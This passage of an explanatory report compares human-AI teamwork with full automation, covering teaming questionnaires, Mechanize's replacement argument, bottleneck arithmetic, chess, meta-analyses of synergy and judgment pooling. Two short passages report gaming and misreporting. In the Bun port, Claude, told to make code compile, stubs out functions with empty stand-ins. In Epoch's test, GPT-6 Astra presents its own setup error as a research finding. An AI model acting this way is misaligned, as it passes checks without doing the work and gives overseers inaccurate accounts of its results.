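A program can also seem like a teammate even if no one gives it a job title. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires to measure this. One has 14 statements about how cooperative a partner seemed, including whether it made its goals clear. The other has nine statements about whether the person and the partner felt like a team and what each contributed. People answer both on a scale from 1 to 6.

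Attig and colleagues tried the questionnaires on 94 students playing *Hanabi*, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on limited hints from a partner. Each student played with another person, with a program whose rules came from human play, and with a program that learned by playing with the first program. The students found out whether a partner was human only after playing, but before rating it.

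| Partner | How cooperative it seemed | Felt like a team |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Program using rules from human play | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Program trained with the rule-based one | 2.4 | 2.8 |

On the full teaming questionnaire, the rule-based program's score did not differ significantly from the human partner's. Contrary to what Groom and Nass expected, people accepted a partner with no humanlike sense of self, at least in a card game where trusting it carried little risk. The program that learned for itself scored far lower. Attig and colleagues had predicted a lower score because its moves are harder to interpret. A partner's predictability seems to have mattered more to people than whether it was human.

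The students rated their own contribution at about 4.6 whichever partner they had, so that part of the questionnaire may measure how people like to see themselves. Attig and colleagues also haven't yet linked the scores to how well a pair performs. They gave drivers using Tesla's trip planner only the cooperation questionnaire, reasoning that the planner has too little agency for people to experience it as part of a team. They may be right, but as a result the study can't show whether drivers feel that way about an ordinary tool.

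### Three questions about one system

Greta Ontrup, Magdalena Wischnewski and eight other researchers argue that "tool or teammate?" combines three separate questions. The functional question is what the system does and how independently it does it. The normative question is what role it should have, including who stays accountable. The experiential question is how people perceive and treat it. Their paper, which they presented at the BritCHI conference in November 2026, is conceptual and reports no new experiments. RC Trust, the German research centre where Ontrup and Wischnewski work, summarises it in *Tool or Team-Mate?*.

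The burst-pipe AI works as a teammate, because its work and the adjuster's depend on each other. For accountability, though, it should be a tool, because the insurer and its staff have to answer for the payment. The adjuster might experience it as either, and her view might change after a bad week.

This resolves much of the dispute. Johnson and colleagues were mainly concerned with how two parties depend on each other's work, while the argument from responsibility is about who is accountable for the outcome, so both can be right about the same system. The distinction also limits what each kind of evidence can prove. For example, *Hanabi* players' feeling that they are a team doesn't show who should be held responsible for a mistake. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, similarly points out that "trust" could mean trust in the AI, in the mixed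 team or in the organisation that uses it.

But designers have to decide whether the AI may interrupt the adjuster, question her plan or propose a different goal. People building a supertool would often decide differently from people building a teammate, even if they agreed about accountability.

The answers also affect one another once people start using the system. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers remained the formal approvers whatever the AI was called, but the label changed how well some of them checked its work. An insurer can't count on its staff to treat an AI as a colleague while they work with it and as a tool when they sign off the payment. Avoiding the word "teammate" might not be enough, since the *Hanabi* program felt like a partner because of how it played. None of these experiments tested whether that feeling makes people less careful when nobody has given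 the AI a job title. If it does, AI that coordinates better could also weaken human checking. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each AI agent with a person who is responsible for its work, and setting review standards so that people don't ask for a second opinion instead of checking the work themselves.

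## The case for replacing people altogether

The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco company, want AI to do jobs alone, whereas advocates of AI teammates and AI tools would keep a person in the job. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn by trial and reward, along with tests of what the agents can do. They noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year and called the potential market "absurdly large". They also argued on moral grounds that completely automating labour could bring "vast abundance", much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. If they are right, keeping a person in a job that AI could do alone denies the extra output to everyone who would have benefited from it.

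Besiroglu has said the company wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a reprinted New York Times column, contrasts this with technology executives' usual assurance that AI will only augment workers. It also describes the narrower belief that the founders can eventually automate most white-collar jobs.

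Leaders of the large AI laboratories have predicted similar systems, though they have not always welcomed the prospect. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. But the comparison to an intern implies that a person still supervises the work, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives "no" as the early answer.

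### The bottleneck

The most precise argument for removing people is that they limit how fast the whole system can work. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about processors in 1967, when he argued that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole job, however fast the rest becomes.

Suppose a complicated insurance claim takes ten hours of work, done one step after another. An adjuster has to do one of those hours herself, and AI does the other nine.

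| Speed of the AI | AI's part | Adjuster's part | Total | Whole job is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1× |
| 10 times a person | 54 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 54 minutes | 5.3× |
| 100 times a person | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes | 9.2× |
| Instant | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 10× |
| 100 times a person, with no adjuster | 6 minutes | 0 | 6 minutes | 100× |

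If a person must do a share *h* of the work and the AI does the rest *s* times faster than a person would, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). When *h* is one tenth, this factor can't exceed 10, however fast the AI is.

Once the AI works at 100 times human speed, making it faster still gains almost nothing while the adjuster still does her hour of work. If the AI does that work too, the whole job becomes about eleven times faster again. A company that has automated nine tenths of a job can therefore gain more speed from automating the last tenth than it gained from all the rest. The table also understates the delay, because the adjuster sleeps, takes weekends and has other claims to deal with, so her hour of work might take two days to arrive.

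Something like this is happening in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, a study run by Google and Google DeepMind. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking what AI produces. In *Science at the Frontier*, a similar study published by OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, on average. They warn that gains in some research tasks may do little for science overall if other essential tasks remain slow.

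But removing the person speeds up the work only until something else slows it down. Testing a hypothesis may require a laboratory experiment that takes three weeks whoever runs it. An insurer without adjusters would still have to wait for the Okafors' plumber to send his report on Thursday. The arithmetic also counts the adjuster's hour as pure delay. If she spends that hour finding an old stain behind a cabinet, a process without her may be much faster but pay the wrong amount.

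### What happened in chess

In chess, the person's contribution shrank until it was hard to detect. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier, when neither used a computer, so the computers seem to have cancelled out much of his advantage. The match didn't test whether a person with a computer was better than a computer alone.

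A 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament let people, computers and any combination of them enter. Teams of people and machines beat the strongest computers, including Hydra, a machine built for chess, as Kasparov described in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three computers at once and beat grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers to look deeply into the right positions.

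Teams of people and chess engines still seemed to be ahead of engines alone in 2014, when they scored 53½ points to the engines' 42 in the Freestyle Battle tournament, though the totals depend partly on how many of each entered. There is little evidence of a human contribution after that. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat a leading engine without losing any of their 100 games. In correspondence chess, whose main federation lets players consult engines and take days over a move, nearly every game between top players now ends in a draw.

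It's hard to date the change, because freestyle tournaments weren't controlled experiments and their entrants used different hardware. The draws could mean that people no longer add anything, or that both sides play too well for any person or machine to improve the result. Either way, the 2005 result is now badly out of date.

Advocates of full automation expect other work to follow the same path as chess, but chess is easier to automate. Its rules define winning exactly, so an engine doesn't have to work out what its owner wants. The engine can also play millions of practice games and learn from every result. An insurance adjuster has neither advantage. She and her manager might disagree about whether a quick partial payment was a good outcome, and they may find out only months later that an estimate was wrong.

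### Competition

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. In a later essay, *The future of AI is already written*, the founders of Mechanize argue that competition will end it. They reason that somebody will build AI able to replace people, whatever the rest of the industry prefers, because it will outcompete AI that only assists them.

Suppose AI alone can settle kitchen claims as well as an adjuster working with AI. The argument is that an insurer could then drop its adjusters, charge less and pay claims faster. Its rivals would lose customers until they did the same, even if their managers liked working with adjusters and their customers liked talking to them.

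The first companies to do this might be new ones. According to the *'tech economics' directory* on Gwern Branwen's website, existing companies are so thoroughly organised around human workers that they have to be rethought before they can exploit automation. An old insurer may give the AI an adjuster's inbox, forms and approval steps, while a new one could design the process without them. This would help explain why capable AI might have little visible effect on a company for years and then replace many of its jobs quickly.

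The whole argument depends on its first step. If the adjuster still improves the result by more than she costs, the same competition rewards the insurer that keeps her. Some customers may also pay more to deal with a person, and a law may require one. Competition spreads whichever arrangement works best under the rules of the market, and that might be a team of people and AI. It is a separate question whether companies would still have enough customers if they all replaced their staff.

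### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

Some large jobs already need very few people. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Many of its crashes came from mistakes in managing memory, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner finished the port in 11 days in May 2026, using Anthropic's Claude.

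1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.
3. One copy of Claude translated each file. Two others looked for errors without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections.
4. Up to 64 copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
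5. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six versions for different operating systems and chips. On one of them, the tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks.
6. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and merged the new code.

The AI would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the same port would have taken three engineers about a year, so he used roughly a hundredth of the human labour. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites by hand also tend to overrun because developers keep adding features to the old version while others are copying it. An 11-day port leaves much less time for that.

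Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it benefits from favorable accounts of Claude. But the developer Willison (2026) found the unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic was already shipping the new code to its customers. The port also introduced 19 known faults, and the team later fixed them all.

The port wasn't fully automated. Sumner decided that it was worth trying and that it should copy the old design closely so his colleagues could still maintain it. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. At one point he told Claude to make the code compile, and it removed the errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the instruction but defeated its purpose. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers to enforce, and the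 problem stopped within a few hours.

Still, it's easy to imagine a better model doing the port without him. Bun's developers had spent years writing tests of what they wanted the program to do, and those tests didn't depend on the programming language. So, as in chess, Claude could try something, find out whether it worked and try again.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on work where success is harder to define. Fortune reported that Mechanize's three founders all came from Epoch, which Besiroglu co-founded in 2022.

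In the first round, in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help, so the round tested full automation rather than teamwork.

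*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch staff scored the models' work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The paper notes that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the criteria they met may have been the easier ones. If a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

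Newer models did no better on that final test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor.

The "none" is a little less striking than it sounds, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing failures even as automation spreads. The jump from 65% to 82% for the leading model in about a month also gives advocates of replacement some encouragement, if the two rounds are comparable.

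Scores on other tests are also low but improving quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model, completed 15.8% of real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best AI agent had completed 2.5% when the test first came out.

### Which faults would a better model remove?

Some of the faults Epoch found were mistakes that any competent researcher would recognize, and a better model could avoid them without knowing anything about its employer. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Hong noticed another such mistake in the models' research work, where they relied on a first attempt instead of improving it.

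The graphic design task is less clear. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one. The examples showed Epoch's taste, so a better model could probably have learned it from them, as a good new designer would.

A model can't work out a preference that nobody has recorded. Hong found that models struggled to identify the key findings of their research. The models may have judged badly, but which finding matters most can also depend on what Epoch's readers already know, what Epoch published last month and what its staff want to study next. An employee who didn't know these things would ask, but the models had nobody to ask during the test.

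An advocate of replacement could answer that the company should give the AI its emails, chats and meeting notes. That would help, but so far it hasn't been enough. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test that supplied thousands of such files for each long office project. Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, and no model met more than half the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks. Much of this shortfall comes from the models' limited ability, since the information was in the files, and better models should do better.

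Sometimes, though, the information doesn't exist yet. A manager may not know what she wants from a report until she has read a draft, and two directors may not have settled which project comes first. A model can't look up a decision that nobody has made, so the company can either keep a person to make it or let the AI decide. Letting the AI decide could make full automation possible, but it would also change who sets the company's goals.

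### What replacement has to prove about a job

To justify removing the adjuster from kitchen claims, an insurer would need to know that the AI can close them without her, including those with antique cabinets or forged reports. Someone other than the vendor should judge the results by the standard the insurer applied to its staff.

The insurer would also need to compare what the adjuster adds with what she costs. Suppose her part of each claim costs $80 in pay and delay, and the errors she catches would cost $4,000 each. She is worth keeping if she catches more than one such error in every 50 claims. Replacing her could become the better choice if a better AI made fewer errors for her to catch, or if customers came to expect payment within minutes, which would make the delay she adds more expensive.

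Success at one job wouldn't prove the founders' larger claim about all work. Mollick (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026) thinks Fable 5.2 is close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer, but he points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. An adjuster, for example, also has to get into the Okafors' kitchen and persuade their builder to wait until Monday.

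## Do people and AI do better together than AI alone?

An insurer deciding whether to keep its adjusters needs to compare an adjuster working with AI to the AI working alone. Most experiments make the easier comparison between people who have AI and people who don't.

### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation is how much better people do with AI than without it. To measure synergy, researchers compare the pair with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks that show how much these measures can differ. The researchers who ran the tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for both.

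| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

A website would have caught more fake hotel reviews by using the AI alone than by having people work with it. Teamwork would have looked like a success if the researchers hadn't tested the AI alone. In the bird task, people were better than the AI, and the two together did better than either alone.

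Augmentation is still the right measure when legal or safety reasons rule out leaving a job to AI alone. An insurer that must have a person work on each claim only needs to know whether AI helps that person.

### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Suppose an AI correctly decides whether an insurance policy covers the damage in 90 out of 100 claims. An adjuster, who would get 75 right alone, reviews its decisions. She corrects 6 of its 10 errors but overturns 8 of its right answers, so the total falls to 88. That is 13 points better than she would do alone (augmentation) but 2 points worse than the AI alone (a synergy of −2). If she overturned only 3 right answers, the total would be 93 and the synergy +3. She corrects 6 errors in both cases, so the difference comes from how many right answers she overturns.

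The pair therefore beats the AI if the adjuster corrects more errors than she introduces. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and she corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *d* of its right answers, the pair's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is higher than *a* when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ad*. For synergy, it also has to be higher than her accuracy working alone. A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and a *d* of zero, so the total stays at 90.

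The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors for her to correct and more right answers that she could wrongly change. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that she always corrects 60% of the errors.

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors she corrects per 1,000 claims | Share of right answers she can overturn before the pair does worse than the AI |
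|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 15% |
| 90% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.6% |

This formula counts every error equally. An adjuster who stops one large fraudulent payment and wrongly delays three small ones has lowered accuracy but may have saved the insurer money. The formula also applies only when a person reviews finished answers. It doesn't cover the burst-pipe team, in which each party's discoveries changed what the other did next.

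### What the experiments found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. A small correction keeps experiments with few participants from exaggerating the effect. If adjusters' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means one group scored 5 points higher on average than the other.

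On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. If that is right, combinations that beat both should become rarer as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

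Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a new analysis limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They used AI agents to find the papers, decide which qualified and extract the numbers. The agents can repeat the process as new studies appear.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
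|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (*g*) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy (*g*) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for synergy | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Results that tested synergy | 370 | 171 |

The two confidence intervals overlap, so the lower figure for 2026 doesn't show that teamwork has got worse. But generative AI doesn't seem to have fixed the problem, even though people can talk to it.

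Fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 results in the new analysis came from experiments that tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may not be typical of the rest. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. When the researchers removed the 8 most unusual of the 54 experiments that measured synergy, the average loss shrank to −0.20.

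The most useful finding for designers is that augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI handled different parts of the task, as advocates of AI teammates would expect. Only 3 experiments in the 2024 collection divided the task this way in advance, and the person usually reviewed a complete answer from the AI. However, the researchers tested many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of tests, so some patterns could be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Synergy could also be higher but still negative, because a smaller loss counts as an improvement.

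Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so the newest models are probably missing from most of the evidence. The researchers also found that smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

The AI agents could have made mistakes too. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and had an AI from another company check samples of its own. That AI agreed with 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the results it checked. The researchers consider their own checks too small to show how reliable the process is.

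### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never told them the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included outcome feedback (the correct answer after each case).

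Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers.

| What people received | Results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

A plausible reason for this is that people need experience to judge an AI's explanations. Suppose the AI tells an adjuster that it raised an estimate because the floorboards look warped. She can't know whether that is a good reason until she has seen how similar claims turned out, so before then a bad explanation may persuade her as much as a good one.

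But the evidence is weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so the data are compatible with no synergy. None of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback, so those that offered it might have used tasks that suited people better. However, the pattern kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features one at a time.

Berger and colleagues also looked at case-by-case data from three studies. Participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as they had useful signals to learn from. Agreeing with the AI more often can raise the pair's performance to the AI's level, but no higher. To do better than the AI, people have to learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong. An adjuster has little chance to learn this if she finds out months later, or never, that an estimate was wrong.

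### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse good advice by treating it as new when it repeats something they already know. Suppose the adjuster has to decide whether the damage came from a burst pipe, which the policy covers, or a slow leak, which it doesn't. At first she thinks the two are equally likely. Then she gets two pieces of evidence:

- A photograph of the stain makes a slow leak 3 times as likely as a burst.
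- The plumber's account makes a burst 5 times as likely as a slow leak.

Together, these give odds of 5 to 3 in favour of a burst. The AI has seen only the photograph, and it correctly reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a slow leak. She has already taken the photograph into account, so its report gives her no new evidence. If she treats the report as new evidence, she counts the photograph twice, gets odds of 9 to 5 in favour of a slow leak, and rejects a claim that she would have paid without the AI's help.

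Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when this mistake, known as correlation neglect, does harm. Their mathematical model includes how strong each party's evidence is, how much of the AI's evidence the person already has, and how much weight she gives that evidence. They call this weight trust, and a trust of 1 means she takes the AI's evidence at face value.

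If she ignores the overlap, the AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone only when the overlap is greater than 1 − *t*/2, where *t* is her trust. With full trust, this can happen only if she already has more than half of the AI's evidence. If she has 90% of it, the AI's evidence must be at least 80% as strong as hers for its advice to help her. If she gives the AI only half weight, the AI's evidence needs to be 60% as strong.

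Some distrust can therefore protect a person from double-counting, but it also wastes advice from a strong AI. With an overlap of 50%, if she trusts the AI fully, the AI alone does better than the pair once its evidence is about 1.6 times as strong as hers. If she gives it half weight at the same overlap, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times.

Kong and colleagues then tested the model on data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They analysed 2,199 cases in which a person answered alone and then again after getting an answer from one of two language models. Across both models, people's accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

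| Model | Person with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's evidence the person already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% | 13% |

People's main mistake was giving the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was far too small for double-counting to do harm, and the data ruled out the possibility that people ignored overlap completely.

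When a person's first answer differed from GPT-4o's, the person chose GPT-4o's answer about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the person's stated confidence and GPT-4o's record on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time and reached 87.7% accuracy, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, a similar rule did worse than the real people, who could read the model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, which the rule couldn't do.

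In the paper's model, a person who ignores overlap can do worse with a weak AI than she would alone, and can do worse with a strong AI than the AI would alone, but the pair never does worse than both. The press release from MIT, where most of the researchers work, makes a stronger claim that the paper doesn't support. According to the release, carried by WebWire as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), a team with a lot of overlap and correlation neglect performs worse than the person or the AI would alone. Double-counting is a risk in principle, but the study's data give little sign that it is common.

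### What counts as the AI working alone

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, also analysed ChatBench and found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The two papers reach opposite conclusions largely because they use very different figures for the AI's accuracy when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann put it at 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, while Kong and colleagues put it at 88% and 79%.

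Kong and colleagues kept only cases in which the AI had committed to a definite answer, which probably raised its score. If that answer came from a conversation, the person may also have helped the AI reach it, for example by rewording the question. Treating the answer as the AI's own work would then hide part of what the person contributed. An insurer should compare its adjusters with the AI as it would run without them, set up as well as the insurer can.

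Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't simply copying it. The researchers estimated that, with GPT-4o, people went from wrong to right on 29% of questions and from right to wrong on about 9%.

Riedl and Weidmann then looked at an older experiment in which 1,621 people received written advice and explanations from an AI but couldn't reply. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than people working without it. Being able to question an AI may therefore help people catch its mistakes. But the two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference in results.

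### Two tests on professional work

Most participants in the experiments on labelling and quizzes had no professional stake in the answer. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on real business problems at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company. The version published in *Organization Science* in June 2026 covers 791 employees.

Each employee spent a day in 2024 developing an idea for their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without a GPT-4 tool. Every pair had one person from commercial and one from research and development. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

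| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also seemed to supply some of the expertise a colleague would have brought. Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared.

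Pairs with AI produced proposals of about the same average quality as individuals with AI. The pairs may have been more likely to produce outstanding proposals. About 15% of them reached the top tenth, compared with about 8% of the individuals, but the gap could be due to chance.

The experiment shows augmentation, but it can't show synergy because nobody tested GPT-4 alone. The AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many of the final proposals, so perhaps GPT-4 could have done nearly as well with one good prompt. The way people chose ideas is one sign that they still had something to add. Each participant or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for pairs with AI. The AI had improved the ideas enough that the ones chosen were still better than those chosen by pairs without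 it.

Four of the researchers worked at P&G, and the company had given money to Harvard Business School, where several of the others worked. The random assignment and blind scoring limit how much these ties could have affected the results.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, came closer to testing AI alone. They randomly sorted 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social-science study. The teams had to rerun the analysis, look for coding errors, and suggest further tests of the findings.

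Some teams had no AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In a third group of teams, ChatGPT led the work. The people on those teams weren't supposed to read the study, data or code themselves, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

| Average result | People only | People assisted by ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
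| Minutes needed, when successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

ChatGPT did not clearly help the teams it assisted. They found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without it, and their small lead on minor errors could be due to chance. People were clearly better than the AI at this work, and the 2024 meta-analysis found synergy on average in such cases. So people who are better than the AI at a task won't necessarily gain from using it.

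Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some participants working with ChatGPT may have shifted responsibility for the work onto it. Participants also became co-authors of the paper regardless of how well they performed, so they had less reason to keep looking for errors than someone whose job depended on finding them.

The result for the ChatGPT-led teams is out of date as a guide to full automation. The events used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues treat the 37% reproduction rate as a lower bound. People had to carry files and error messages to and from ChatGPT, whereas current AI agents can run and fix code by themselves for hours. These agents would probably reproduce far more of the studies, but it is less clear how they would compare with people at noticing that an analysis is wrong.

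### Combining separate judgments

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. An organisation can instead have the person and the AI judge each case separately, then combine their answers with a formula. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers pool judgments this way.

For the question of what caused the water damage, pooling would work like this:

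1. The adjuster and the AI each assess the claim without seeing the other's answer. She gives odds of 6 to 1 in favour of a burst pipe, and the AI gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a slow leak.
2. The formula adjusts each set of odds for how reliable that judge has been in the past, and for any evidence they share. Suppose that no adjustment is needed here.
3. It multiplies the odds. Six to one for a burst and two to one against gives 3 to 1 in favour of a burst, so the insurer pays.

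The AI might win most disagreements because it is usually more confident and more accurate. But the adjuster can outvote it on claims where she is sure and it isn't, which is how a weaker judge can improve on a stronger one. This also avoids the main problem in ChatBench, because the adjuster doesn't have to decide how much weight to give the AI's judgment.

The gain depends on how much the adjuster knows that the AI doesn't. In the model by Kong and colleagues, perfect weighting never does worse than the better judge, and it does better unless the AI already has all of the person's evidence. Applying their equations to an AI that is right 90% of the time and an adjuster who is right 75% of the time gives these results:

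| Share of the adjuster's evidence that the AI already has | Accuracy after pooling |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| Half | 90.8% |
| All | 90.0% |

An adjuster would therefore add little by looking at the same photographs as the AI, but could add more by visiting the Okafors' kitchen.

Pooling has drawbacks. Someone needs records of past cases to set the weights, and bad weights can make the result worse than the AI alone. The person and the AI both have to do the whole task, so pooling saves no labour. It also suits questions with a fixed set of answers better than open-ended work. Pooling is barely teamwork, since the members never interact. The adjuster's idea to check the ceiling came from an exchange between her and the AI, and a formula would not have produced it.

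Even real synergy may be worth less than it costs. Suppose again that the adjuster's part of each claim costs $80 and that each error costs $4,000. If the AI is right 90% of the time, pooling her independent judgment with the AI's prevents about 2.6 errors per 100 claims, which is worth about $105 a claim. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same adjuster raises accuracy only to about 99.2%. That gain is worth about $9 a claim, so the insurer would lose about $71 on every claim by keeping her.

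## What an AI must model to share a person's goal

An insurer can use a formula to combine an adjuster's judgment with an AI's, even if the AI has no model of why she wants the Okafors' claim paid by Friday. An AI that prompts her to check the ceiling must model what she is trying to do, because a prompt helps only if it serves that goal. Most definitions of a human-AI team require a common goal, but this leaves open what it takes for software to share one with a person.

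### What it means to share a goal

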